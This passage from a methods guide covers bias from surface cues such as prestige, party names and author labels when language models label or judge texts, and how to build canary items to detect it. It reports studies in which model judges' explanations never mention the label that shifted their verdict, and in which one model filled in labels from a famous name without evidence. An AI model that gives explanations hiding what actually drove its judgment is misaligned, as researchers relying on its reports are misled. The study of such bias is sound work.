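The comparison also did not include a version of the question with no backer, so it is unclear whether the famous names helped or the unknown one hurt. Kazemi's name differs from the other two in apparent national origin as well as in fame. The shift is also smaller than the 16.5 points that one rewording of the same question produced, although the near-identical results for Thiel and Musk suggest that changing the name is not enough by itself to cause the shift.

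### When is a source evidence?

An item's source is a surface cue if changing it, while keeping the text the same, could never change the correct label. Otherwise, the source is evidence, and the model may use it if the codebook allows.

| Question in the codebook | Source | Could the source change the correct label? |
|---|---|---|
| Which business will succeed? | A famous investor | Yes, because backing affects success |
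| Which business plan is better written? | A famous investor | No |
| Is this manuscript clearly argued? | The author's university | No |
| Is this applicant a strong researcher? | The journal that published the applicant's work | Yes, because journals select papers |
| Is this statement for or against immigration? | A political party | Only if the question is what the party meant |

A model can give too much weight even to real evidence, and a researcher may have good reason to exclude that evidence. If a study tests whether famous investors pick better business plans, and the quality scores already reflect the investor's name, the result is partly circular.

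In *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models*, Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026) had four fairly small models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini, score applicants from 0 to 10 for research posts, grants, loans and similar purposes. The applicants had the same credentials except for their university (MIT or the University of Guayaquil in Ecuador) and the journal that had published their work (*Nature* or a little-known journal that Leyva-Vázquez edits). A paper in *Nature* raised the average score by 1.94 points, and MIT raised it by 0.34.

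The paper treats both effects as prestige bias. But for a research post, an article in *Nature* is a real achievement, so part of the 1.94 points is probably justified. The case for bias is stronger for business loans, where a university's prestige has little obvious relevance. In a separate experiment with four universities, prestige raised loan scores by 0.28 points, more than in any of the other four areas.

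The university also mattered less when the applicant had published in *Nature* (0.15 points) than in the little-known journal (0.53 points). The models may have used the university to fill a gap in the evidence, or the *Nature* applicants' scores may have had less room to rise because they were already high.

Models do not always favour the more prestigious side, either. In *Need or Reputation?* (AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan, 2026), five models played a professor who could share an article, dataset or CV with only one of two people. The three large models tended to choose people from poorer countries. The two small ones favoured people from the Global North, a group of mostly wealthy countries, regardless of how rich the particular country was. However, the models were choosing whom to help, not judging the quality of anyone's work.

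### Party names on political statements

In 2018, the political scientists Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik and Thomas Meyer tested whether party names affect human coders. Ten coders read 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos and labelled each as positive, negative or neutral/unclear. The researchers had removed the real party names and attached one of four party names, or none, at random. Coders labelled statements attributed to the Greens more positively and those attributed to the far-right Freedom Party more negatively. The names of the two centre parties had no detectable effect.

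Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, repeated the experiment with GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and two 70-billion-parameter Llama models. Each model saw every statement with each party name attached and with no name, and labelled each version ten times at temperature 0. They used the majority label for each version. The table shows how far each party name shifted the log-odds of a more positive label, compared with no name.

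| Party named | Human coders | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Greens (left) | +1.18 | +2.37 |
| Social Democrats (centre-left) | 0.00 | +1.10 |
| People's Party (centre-right) | −0.09 | −0.40 |
| Freedom Party (far right) | −0.92 | −2.93 |

The models therefore reacted to centre parties as well, but the evidence is much stronger for the Social Democrats than for the People's Party. For the People's Party, the estimate was −0.09 for people (standard error 0.21) and −0.40 for models (standard error 0.15), a difference that could easily be chance. In a simpler regression that ignored differences between statements, the models' estimate was −0.09, the same as the people's estimate above.

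Averaged over all statements, the Greens' name raised the models' probability of a positive label by 13.9 percentage points, and the Freedom Party's name lowered it by 15.9. For a typical statement, which the models would usually label neutral, the Greens' name raised that probability by 45.6 points, from about 14% to 60%. The average effect is much smaller because many statements were clearly positive or negative, and a party name rarely changed their labels.

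Vallejo Vera and Driggers compare the 45.6 points with 22 points for the human coders and conclude that party names affect models more. Part of the gap may arise because log-odds measure a shift relative to the random variation in the labels, and a majority of ten nearly identical runs varies much less than the answers of ten different people. The same underlying reaction would therefore look larger in the models.

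Whether the shifts are errors depends on the codebook. One of the statements was "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy", which could mean almost anything. Knowing the party helps a reader guess what the policy would be. The party name is legitimate evidence if the codebook defines the label as the party's position, but a surface cue if the label should cover only what the sentence expresses. This matters most when a study uses the labels to compare parties, because the differences it finds might reflect the model's existing associations with them.

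Swapping politicians' names in otherwise identical sentences gives a clearer test. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025) did this and had models label the sentiment towards each politician. They gave left-leaning politicians more positive labels and far-right politicians more negative ones. The bias appeared in every language tested and was strongest in English, French and Spanish. These differences are hard to defend as interpretation, because the sentences expressed the same sentiment whichever politician they named.

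Nationality can have a similar effect. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models rate how far they agreed with various statements. Agreement fell in all four when the prompt attributed a statement to a person from China instead of a person of unspecified nationality.

### Authors and universities in peer review

Howell and colleagues had GPT-4o mini act as editor and reviewer for ten articles from *PNAS*, a leading scientific journal. They replaced the real authors with invented ones, pairing each of 40 names with each of four universities, two prestigious (Harvard and Stanford) and two less prestigious (Bridgewater State and California State University, Stanislaus). They ran each combination 50 times per article, which gave 80,000 answers to each question.

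A less prestigious university lowered the editor's quality score by 0.5% in the physical sciences, 1.1% in the biological sciences and 1.7% in the social sciences. All three effects remained significant after a correction for the large number of tests, but they were small, at less than 2 points on a scale that ended at 100.

The reviewer's quality score fell by 0.6% overall. By field, only the effect in the physical sciences (−0.5%) survived the correction.

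Prestige had a less certain effect on rejection. The share of reviews recommending rejection was 6.7% for the prestigious universities and 7.2% for the less prestigious ones, with a p-value of 0.045. In the biological sciences the share was 1.6 percentage points higher for the less prestigious universities, just short of significance, and in the other two fields it hardly differed. One result for rejection did remain significant after correction. The gap between women and men was 1.6 points less favourable to women at the less prestigious universities than at the prestigious ones.

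The paper gives most prominence to a different finding, that showing any author at all lowered rejection recommendations by 1.7 percentage points, about a quarter of the average rate. But only 500 answers came from prompts without an author, so the difference amounts to 8 or 9 rejections. Howell and colleagues report it as significant, though chance alone could plausibly produce a difference that size.

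All ten articles were good enough for *PNAS*, so few were close to rejection. A small shift in log-odds would change more decisions among borderline submissions, and the researchers expect a larger penalty there, but they did not test this. GPT-4o mini is also now an old model.

They also argue that prestige can't have been evidence in their experiment, because the content was identical. This is convincing for a score of the manuscript's quality, but less so for a decision to publish, since an editor also has to consider things the text can't show, such as how carefully a laboratory handled its samples. An affiliation might be slight evidence of that even when two manuscripts are identical.

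### Human, expert or machine?

Some labels describe the kind of author without naming anyone. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested such labels on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model chose the better text in 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of simple explanations from Reddit, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench. People wrote all the texts. The researchers labelled each text, then swapped the two labels in each pair.

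For example, GPT-4o chose the first answer in 62% of pairs when that answer was labelled "expert" and the second was labelled "unknown source". When the researchers swapped the labels, the model chose the first answer in 44%. They call this 18-point difference the verdict shift rate. The table shows the shift towards the label named first.

| Labels compared | GPT-4o, explanations | Gemini, explanations | GPT-4o, stories | Gemini, stories |
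|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert or unknown | 18 | – | – | – |
| Human or unknown | 7 | 3 | 14 | 6 |
| Human or language model | 4 | 6 | 16 | 22 |
| Language model or unknown | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Written in 2025 or in 1950 | 30 | 16 | 16 | 4 |

The researchers conclude that the models prefer experts to other humans, humans to language models, and language models to unknown sources. The evidence that they prefer experts to other humans comes from one model and one dataset. Many of the other shifts are only 3 to 7 verdicts out of 100. They all point the same way, but each is weak evidence on its own. These are net shifts, so the share of verdicts that changed may be higher.

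Some of the labels are reasonable evidence of an explanation's quality. An expert is more likely to be right about a factual question, and an answer from 1950 may be out of date. That could be why the date mattered more for explanations than for stories. The preference for human authors in the stories is harder to justify, because the task was to choose the better piece of writing, which can be judged from the text alone.

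*The human-authorship halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) compared this preference in models and people. Haverals and Martin took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one anecdote in 99 styles, and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. Then 556 people and 13 models chose which version better matched the intended style, such as a sonnet or Cockney speech. Some saw no author labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw swapped labels.

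| Labels shown | People choosing GPT-4's version | Models choosing GPT-4's version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |
| Swapped minus correct | 13.7 points | 34.3 points |

The label is a surface cue, because the correct answer can't depend on it, and it affected the models about two and a half times as much as the people. The models shifted by similar amounts when the labels were "human-authored" and "AI-authored", and even when the machine was called "an award-winning AI", so Queneau's fame was not the reason. In a second experiment, in which 14 models did both the writing and the judging, the shift was 25.8 points.

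Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, found the opposite pattern. They asked 505 people, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to rate how logical online comments were on a five-point scale. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as arguing that a practice must be right because it is traditional. People rated these flawed comments at 3.35 when they were labelled "written by human", 2.53 when they had an AI label and 2.40 when they had no label. The models' ratings hardly depended on the label, and their ratings did not differ significantly between any two labels after correction.

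Haverals and Martin put two texts with contrasting labels side by side, while Nahar and colleagues showed one comment at a time. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because labels can also affect how models judge single texts. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, rate sets of story ideas on a seven-point scale. The average score was about 4.9 when the prompt described a set as the model's own selection and 4.5 when it attributed the set to another language model. Who had actually selected the ideas had almost no effect on the scores.

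A more likely explanation is that the models were asked different kinds of question. Whether an argument commits a fallacy depends on its structure, and there is often a definite answer. Literary style and the promise of a story idea leave much more room for opinion, so the model is probably less certain and a label can change its answer. An experiment that used the same models and labels on both kinds of question would show whether this explanation is right.

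### Small averages can hide large effects

*Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) tested whether a document's filename affects its score. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon rated the writing in four of Popov's own documents from 0 to 10. The filename was neutral or ended in "from Sergey", "from Chen", "from ChatGPT", "from Claude" or "from Gemini". Each model scored each document 152 times under each filename.

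The average effects were small. Compared with the neutral and Sergey versions, a chatbot's name lowered GPT's scores by 0.09 points and Gemini's by 0.20, and raised Claude's by 0.12. The effects on individual documents were several times larger. With Claude as the judge, the largest difference between two filenames on the same document was 0.85 points, nearly half the gap between the documents Claude rated highest and lowest.

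These larger effects often went in opposite directions on different documents. Claude scored a sample exam answer 0.75 points higher when the filename credited Claude instead of a rival chatbot, but scored a book extract 0.56 points lower and an article about chess 0.49 points lower. The average difference across the four documents was only −0.10. Gemini's scores for "Chen" and "Sergey" differed by just 0.05 on average, but Chen scored 0.24 higher on the exam answer and 0.35 lower on the book extract.

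Four documents are too few to generalise from, so Popov repeated the test with 90 texts written by language models. This time all three judges gave lower scores under chatbots' names than under people's names, by 0.11 to 0.13 points. Only 18% of the variation that filenames caused in Claude's scores came from a steady preference for some names over others, compared with about 63% for GPT and Gemini. The rest came from name effects that differed from text to text.

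A researcher who checked only the average would therefore miss most of the effect on Claude's scores. Subtracting the average from every score would not help much, since the correction would be wrong for most texts.

The effect also depends on how the document reaches the model. Popov's software removed the names of uploaded files, so the prompt had to include the filename as text. In a small follow-up on the exam answer, naming Claude in the filename raised Claude's score by 0.69 points in the original setup, made no difference in another, and lowered it by 0.28 points when the model opened an actual file.

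### Do models mention the name in their explanations?

In *The Silent Judge*, neither model's explanations ever mentioned a label. They referred to clarity, fluency or completeness instead, so researchers could not tell from the explanations that a model had preferred an answer because it was labelled as an expert's.

A low count of label mentions is less revealing when the labels had little effect. If swapping two labels changes 4 verdicts out of 100, accurate explanations would mention the labels only a few times. The models were also told to judge correctness and clarity and to explain briefly why the chosen answer was better, which encouraged them to comment on the content.

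In a follow-up study, *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested six models from 2024 and 2025 with more kinds of labels and found some large shifts. Claude 3 Haiku shifted by 71 points towards stories labelled as written in 2025 rather than 1950, and none of its explanations mentioned the date. Qwen3 235B shifted by 74 points towards stories by authors described as educated, but only 13% of its explanations mentioned education. At most 2% of any model's explanations mentioned whether the author was a human or a language model.

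Models sometimes mentioned a label that had almost no effect. Qwen3 mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its explanations on ELI5, yet its verdicts shifted by only 3 points. It mentioned education in 76% of its explanations on that dataset. Explanations are therefore an unreliable guide to which labels affected a verdict, since a model can also follow a label without mentioning it.

Peer reviews written by models can mention prestige more explicitly. In the examples published in *Justice in Judgment* (2025), Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite often raised a lower-ranked university as a possible concern but never mentioned a higher-ranked one. QwQ-32B, an open-weight model, sometimes praised the higher-ranked university and gave that paper a better rating. In a few cases it mentioned the lower-ranked university and then rated that paper higher. Reading such reviews can reveal a bias, but measuring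 its size requires comparing labels with the name changed.

### Removing names

The simplest remedy is to remove any name that isn't part of the construct before labelling. Camuffo and colleagues recommend this and advise researchers to document what they removed. Howell and colleagues consider removal more reliable than telling the model to be fair, because earlier work found that such instructions reduce bias only superficially or inconsistently. Removing names is also easier to enforce with a model than with human reviewers, since the model receives only the text the researcher sends.

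Every item needs the same treatment, because a missing name can itself act as a cue. The low ranking of "unknown source" in *The Silent Judge* suggests this, and Popov found that unlabelled documents often scored lower than those with a person's name. If half of the texts in a corpus name their authors, deleting only the names on a list could still leave some texts with names and others without. Replacing every name with the same placeholder, such as "the author" or "the party", avoids this.

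The harder problem is that the model may still recognize the source from the text itself. When Howell and colleagues checked their ten articles, GPT-4o mini could name who wrote six of them. The published versions appeared after its training data ended, but that data had probably included earlier drafts and news coverage. The researchers altered the titles and abstracts until the model could no longer identify anyone.

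Asking the model to guess a text's source is a useful check, but a failed guess does not prove that the text is anonymous. A model that can't name the author may still associate a method with wealthy laboratories, or a phrase with the far right. Altering the text to hide such clues can also change its meaning, as can rewriting texts to equalise their length.

The choice of content alone can identify a source. In an experiment by Chae and colleagues, ten models chose sets of story ideas from the same 200 prewritten sentences, so the sets did not differ in style. A simple classifier still identified which model had chosen a set 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance.

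Ordinary text contains many more clues, some of which may affect the scores. Under a neutral filename, Gemini 4 Argon scored texts by Google's models 0.55 points higher than expected from its general severity and the quality of the writers. GPT-6.1 Sol favoured texts by OpenAI's models by 0.34 points, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 marked texts by Anthropic's models down by 0.28. The models may recognise their own family's writing or simply have similar preferences in style, and removing the filename makes no difference in either case.

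Removing names can also remove information needed to apply the codebook. Without the party's name, a coder may be unable to tell what "a modern and objective immigration policy" means, and should then label it "unclear". If the study is about what parties want, it makes more sense to keep the name and state in the codebook how the model should use it.

A researcher can test for these problems by labelling a sample three times, with the real names, with placeholders, and with the names swapped between texts. If placeholders change more labels than the paraphrase floor, the names were influencing the labels. If they change few, the names may have little effect, or the model may be recognising the sources without them. The swapped version helps to distinguish these two cases, because a model that relies on names will often change its label when the name changes, even if removing the name had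 no effect. But a swapped name can contradict the text, and that contradiction may change the label instead.

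## How are canary items built, scored and read?

Camuffo and colleagues define canary items as items in which superficial cues, such as length or prestige, conflict with the ground truth. They recommend using these items to detect deference, which means letting a cue decide a label that the content should decide. Because the researcher already knows the correct label, a canary item can show both whether a cue influences the label and which label is right. Swapping a name shows only whether the name influences the label.

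Their own demonstrations include no canary experiment. The closest is an appendix example in which a business-school instructor had a model comment on 120 case analyses. Some students felt that the model rewarded length and polish over substance. The instructor then added a line to the rubric favouring brevity with depth, but the example doesn't test whether the students were right.

Larger experiments on the same principle had mixed results. In one, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 85% to 26% when the more informative of two answers was wrong. In another, three newer models never followed a famous name that contradicted the text, but one of them sometimes relied on the name when the text gave no evidence.

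Canary items differ from canary strings, which are unique sequences of characters that benchmark authors put in their files. AI developers can search for the string and exclude those files from their training data. A model that can reproduce the string probably trained on text that contained it. Adding a canary string to any published set of canary items makes sense, although not every developer filters for these strings.

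### Gold questions and misleading answers

Crowdsourcing researchers have long used gold questions, which have known answers, to find careless workers. According to *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021), they usually mix these questions into the ordinary work so that workers can't recognise them. A large batch with only a few gold questions is a poor design, because workers can work together to identify those few and answer them with extra care.

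A clue outside the content can also reveal the answer. For *Ensuring Reliable Participation in Subjective Video Quality Tests Across Platforms* (2025), researchers invited 26 workers who had behaved suspiciously in earlier studies. Their answers suggested that some were using the video files' metadata to pass the gold questions. The researchers then wrote new gold questions without this clue and used them to reject 38.8% of submissions. The average rating of lightly compressed videos, which should look the same as the originals, was −1.92 with the old gold questions and −0.09 with the new ones, on a scale where 0 means no difference.

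A model can pass ordinary gold questions and still be swayed by length or prestige, because nothing in those questions makes the wrong answer appealing. The LLMBar benchmark, from *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023), tests model judges with worse answers that are meant to appeal. In 319 of its 419 pairs of answers, the worse answer departs from the instruction but often looks better on the surface. The other 100 pairs come mostly from existing human comparisons, and their worse answers have no deliberate appeal.

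A judge that does worse on the 319 misleading pairs may be relying on surface cues, or those pairs may just be harder. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by writing several versions of each canary item that differ only in the cue.

### Building the items

1. **Choose one cue.** It should vary in the corpus and have no bearing on the correct label under the codebook.
2. **Fix the correct label independently of the model.** The researcher can write a decisive fact into the text, take the answer from a reliable record, or have several people label a version without the cue.
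3. **Write three matched versions.** The cue agrees with the correct label in one, conflicts with it in another and is absent from the third.
4. **Have people check them.** The versions should differ only in the cue, and the correct label should be the same in all three.
5. **Mix them into the corpus unmarked.** They need the same format, prompt and kind of file name as the real texts. The researcher removes them again before analysing the corpus.

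Labels from a second language model are not enough for step 2. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) used two models to audit an automatic scorer, but cautions that neither supplies ground truth. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) recommends gold questions with highly certain answers, which is also good advice for canary items.

*MisleadQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions with misleading passages, shows how step 4 can be done. Six people reviewed a sample of 150 items, two per item. They checked, among other things, whether the true passage supported the correct answer, whether the false passage supported the wrong one, and whether the passages differed only in that answer. Both reviewers approved 149 of the 150 items.

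However, the checkers could see the intended answers, so their approval is better evidence that the items were well made than that the answers were right. For canary items, people should label the version without the cue first, before they learn the intended answer. Cues can influence people too, as party names did in the Austrian experiment.

Step 5 is easier with models than with people, because an item in one query can't affect how a model labels a repeat of it in a separate query. But a researcher who sends many texts in one query should put different versions of the same item in different queries.

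*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb that, for crowd workers, the number of gold questions should be the square root of the number of labels, which is 100 for a corpus of 10,000 texts. When a model does the labeling, the number should depend on how precisely the researcher wants to measure deference, not on the size of the corpus. A test with 100 items, three versions of each item and 20 draws of each version requires 6,000 labels, which cost about $20 at a third of a cent per label.

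### A verbosity item and a prestige item

This invented item tests whether a model defers to length:

> Which plan has stronger evidence of demand? The plan with more paying customers has the stronger evidence. Answer only A or B.
>
> Plan A: We deliver lunches to offices. After six months, we have 40 paying customers.
>
> Plan B: We deliver lunches to offices. After six months, we have 12 paying customers. Lunch is an important part of the working day, and people who work in offices have to eat it somewhere. Our lunches are for exactly these people. We care about what we do, and we look forward to doing more of it in the months ahead.

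The correct answer is A, but plan B is longer, so the cue conflicts with the truth. In the version where the cue agrees, the last three sentences of plan B move to the end of plan A. In the version without the cue, neither plan contains them. Half the items should put the correct plan second, to offset any preference for the first answer.

This one tests prestige:

> Is the design of this study strong or weak? It is strong if the researchers assigned people to groups at random, and weak otherwise. Answer only "strong" or "weak".
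>
> Researchers at Harvard University offered 200 volunteers a course on sleeping better. A month later, the 90 who chose to take the course were sleeping 40 minutes longer than the 110 who declined.

The correct answer is "weak", because the volunteers chose their own groups, but Harvard's reputation suggests "strong". One version of the item removes this cue by omitting the university. Another names an obscure college instead, so that the cue agrees with the correct answer.

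If every study in the set had a weak design, a model that always answered "weak" would score 100%. Half of the items should therefore describe random assignment. In those items, the Harvard name suggests the correct label and the obscure college's name suggests the wrong one. That model then scores 50% on all three versions.

### Scoring the items

The main result is the difference in accuracy between two versions of the same items:

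deference gap = accuracy when the cue agrees − accuracy when it conflicts

The length bias measure described earlier is the same calculation with length as the cue. These are invented results for two models, with 100 items per version.

| | Cue agrees | Cue absent | Cue conflicts | Deference gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 92% | 88% | 74% | 18 points |
| Model 2 | 70% | 69% | 68% | 2 points |

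Model 1 is more accurate than model 2 on every version, but its labels shift toward the answer the cue suggests. Removing the cue from the texts would help with this. The cue barely affects model 2's labels, but model 2 is weak at the task, so the remedy is a clearer codebook or a different model.

The version without the cue shows where the gap comes from. For model 1, a conflicting cue lowers accuracy by 14 points and an agreeing one raises it by 4. The 4-point gain is also deference, because the model relied on an irrelevant cue to reach the right label.

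With 100 items, these figures are still imprecise. If the versions are treated as separate samples, the standard error of model 1's gap is:

√(0.92 × 0.08 / 100 + 0.74 × 0.26 / 100) = 0.052

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about 8 to 28 points, so there is clear evidence of deference, but its size is uncertain. For model 2, the interval runs from about −11 to +15 points, so a moderate gap is still possible.

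Because the versions are matched, the researcher can also compare them item by item. Suppose model 1 labels 21 items correctly only when the cue agrees and 3 only when it conflicts. The interval then narrows slightly, to about 9–27 points. McNemar's statistic is (21 − 3)² / (21 + 3) = 13.5, well above the usual threshold of 3.84.

Detecting a smaller gap takes many more items. If accuracy were 92% on one version and 87% on the other, the researcher would need nearly 290 items per version for the interval around the difference to exclude zero, treating the versions as separate samples.

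A perfect score on a small set of canary items is weak evidence that a model is reliable. A model that fails 9.5% of such items still has a 5% chance of passing 30 in a row (0.905³⁰ ≈ 0.05), so its true failure rate could be up to about 10% even if it passes all 30. After n items without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, which is 3% for 100 items and 1% for 300.

When there are more than two possible labels, the researcher should also count wrong labels that follow the cue separately from other mistakes. In *When the Text Is Silent*, about 6% of Claude Sonnet 5.5's occupation labels were wrong when the text only hinted at an occupation that conflicted with a famous person's. None of the wrong labels matched the famous person's occupation, so the model had misread the text rather than followed the cue.

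### Reusing the items after a model update

Camuffo and colleagues also suggest putting canary items in an audit set, a fixed collection of texts that the researcher relabels whenever the model or its settings change. They recommend 100 items by default and consider 30 to 50 enough for simple categories. The study can continue if kappa changes by less than 0.05, but the researcher should stop and find the cause if it changes by 0.10 or more.

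These thresholds are too fine for the smaller sets. With 50 items and evenly balanced yes and no labels, each extra mistake lowers kappa by about 0.04, so two are enough to cross the first threshold. Ordinary variation between runs could produce two extra mistakes even if the model hasn't changed. Running the audit set several times before the update would show how much kappa normally varies.

### Why can high accuracy hide deference?

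In most corpora, surface cues usually agree with the correct label or have little to do with it. Suppose that the cue conflicts with the truth in 5% of texts and agrees in the rest. Model 1's overall accuracy is then:

0.95 × 92% + 0.05 × 74% = 91.1%

This is less than one point below its accuracy when the cue agrees. A random check of 200 texts would contain only about ten with a conflicting cue, and the model would get two or three of them wrong, too few for most researchers to notice a pattern.

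*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* shows the same effect in real data. In the study, vision-language models, which process images as well as text, compared two answers to a question about an image. Their accuracy was the share of pairs in which they chose the answer people preferred. One question asked for the name of a park. The correct answer was that the photograph did not show the name, while the wrong answer gave one and claimed it was written on a bench.

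The cue was informativeness, meaning how much explanation, context or detail an answer added. GPT-4o was right in 85.3% of pairs where the better answer was also more informative, but in only 26.3% of misleading pairs, where the better answer was less informative, a gap of 59 points. Misleading pairs made up 32% of the benchmark, so GPT-4o's overall accuracy was about 66%. If they had made up 5%, its accuracy would have been 82%. When the researchers removed pairs until half of those left were misleading, the judges' accuracy fell to around 55%, only slightly better than guessing.

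The models often answered a question correctly when asked directly but then chose the wrong answer as judges, so misreading the image does not fully explain their failures. Removing the image lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by only 1 point. When the model first corrected both answers against the image and merged them into a reference for the comparison, its accuracy rose to 45.3% on misleading pairs and 90.1% on the other pairs, which still left a gap of about 45 points.

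These were not matched versions of the same items, so the misleading pairs may also have been harder for other reasons. GPT-4o itself decided which answers were more informative, and all the judges are now old models. The arithmetic still applies to current models, but the exact gap may be different.

### Matched controls show whether a warning works

An obvious remedy is to tell the model not to trust the cue. Canary items can show whether the model then makes fewer mistakes from trusting it. To check whether the instruction causes new mistakes, the researcher also needs matched controls, which are items on which ignoring or distrusting the cue would be wrong.

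Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested whether judges notice that an answer cites a document that a newer one has replaced. They used 48 replacements from the official index of internet standards, so the correct labels did not depend on anyone's opinion. The judges saw both documents' titles, dates and abstracts. For each answer that cited a replaced document, there were three correct answers for comparison:

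- a control, which cited the newer document;
- a date control, which cited the old document for a date before its replacement;
- a decoy, which cited a different old document that a newer one had updated but not replaced.

In a pilot, Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of the 48 outdated citations and would have looked like a good judge without the date controls. But it also objected to 43 of the 48 controls, which showed that it was rejecting old documents without checking whether they were still valid on the date in question.

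In the main experiment, the judges also received a line from a record of replacements. Shah and colleagues had deleted half the replacements from this record, so it wrongly listed 24 replaced documents as still in force. In one condition, they added a true warning that the record was incomplete. The table shows how many of these 24 faults the judges caught and how many of the 48 decoys they wrongly flagged as replaced.

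| Judge | Faults caught: texts only | With record | With record and warning | Decoys flagged: texts only | With record | With record and warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 | 9 | 4 | 7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 1 |

Every judge caught fewer faults with the incomplete record than with no record. The same happened when the researchers deleted a different random half of the replacements, and when the line said only that no replacement was recorded, which was true.

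The warning appears to have nearly fixed the detection of faults for three of the four judges, but it also brought back most of the false alarms. Claude's improvement on faults was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The record was right about every decoy, so a judge that weighed it against the texts would have had no reason to flag more of them. The judges seem to have gone back to relying on the texts alone instead of making better use of both sources.

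A record of replacements is normally good evidence, and the judges had no reason to doubt it before the warning, so it is not a surface cue in the usual sense. But the method also applies to surface cues. If a prompt tells a model to ignore length, the researcher should also include items in which the longer text is better, in case the model overcorrects as the newer reward models did.

Shah and colleagues also counted a fault as caught only if the judge gave the right reason. When Claude saw only the texts, it raised some objection to 19 of the 48 controls, but never because it thought the document had been replaced. If any objection had counted, its false-alarm rate on these controls would have been 40% instead of zero.

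With so few items, the choice of items also matters. In the pilot, Claude caught 11 of 12 faults from the texts and 10 with the incomplete record. In the main experiment, it caught 17 from the texts and 9 with the incomplete record. Shah and colleagues attribute most of the difference between the pilot and the main experiment to which replacements they had deleted.

### What if the text contains no evidence?

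A canary item normally contains a cue that contradicts evidence in the text. *When the Text Is Silent* also tested items with no such evidence. Its researchers wrote short texts about ordinary people who shared a name with one of 995 public figures. Three models had to label each person's occupation, age group, country and gender using only what the text stated or clearly implied, and could answer "cannot determine".

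In one version, the text contradicted what the models knew about the famous person, for example by describing a 58-year-old plumber in Winnipeg. This is a canary item whose cue is the famous name. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna never gave the famous person's label instead of the one in the text on any of 995 names, so the failure rate for texts like these is probably below about 0.3%.

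In another version, the text named a famous person but mentioned only details such as joining a choir. Claude and Gemini always answered "cannot determine" for occupation, age and country. GPT-5.6 Luna gave the famous person's occupation in 17.0% of cases, age group in 14.9% and country in 6.8%. For example, it labelled Sheryl Crow's occupation as entertainment although the text mentioned only long walks and a vegetable garden. It never gave these answers when the same text contained an invented name.

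GPT-5.6 Luna would have scored perfectly if every canary item had contained conflicting evidence. Comparing its labels with a biographical database would not have revealed that it gave specific labels without evidence either, because 354 of those 359 labels were true of the famous person. To detect the problem, the researcher would have to include texts with no evidence, for which "cannot determine" is the correct label.

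The wording of the instructions affected how often the model used that option. Promising a bonus for every specific label raised the rate of occupations that the text didn't support from 17.0% to 29.3%. A warning that inaccurate annotators would lose their place on the project, which a researcher might add to encourage careful work, raised it to 25.7%.

Two changes completely removed the unsupported occupations, ages and countries. One was a reminder that the person might only share a name with someone famous, and the other was replacing the name with a placeholder. With the reminder, GPT-5.6 Luna labelled gender less often even when the text indicated it, and its accuracy on those texts fell from 85.9% to 77.7%. With the placeholder, its accuracy rose to 100%, because the pronouns were still there and the name no longer distracted from them.

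A model that passes the test on one kind of label may fail it on another. Gemini never filled in a missing occupation from memory, but when it rated job applicants' suitability for leadership from notes about their hobbies, a famous name raised the average rating by 0.28 points on a ten-point scale. A researcher who needs both labels and ratings should therefore write canary items for each.

Camuffo and colleagues also recommend allowing a model to answer that it cannot judge, because a cue is more likely to determine its choice if it has to pick a label without evidence. An extra option can also reveal conflicts that a model would otherwise not report. Gemini initially passed 23 of 24 faults without comment, but when Shah and colleagues let judges report that the record and the texts disagreed, it did so for 14 of the 24. The other judges rarely or never used the option.

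Abstentions need their own column in the results. Suppose two models are right on 74% of items with a conflicting cue. The first follows the cue on the other 26%, while the second follows it on 6% and abstains on 20%. Their accuracy is the same, but the first defers to the cue much more often. The second model's abstentions may still be a problem if the text contained enough evidence for a label.

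### Where do canary items fall short?

The most basic difficulty with canary items is that they need a clear answer, while cues, like roles, change labels mainly on borderline texts. A model can therefore pass every canary item and still follow the same cue on harder texts. Researchers can make the correct answer less obvious, which helps as long as people still agree on it. Where people disagree, researchers can add or remove the cue and count how many labels change, as in a flip test, without deciding which label is right.

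Artificial items may also differ from the texts in the corpus. *When the Text Is Silent* used texts only a few sentences long and acknowledges that real documents are longer and messier. Editing real texts from the corpus is usually better than writing new ones, but the edits still need checking.

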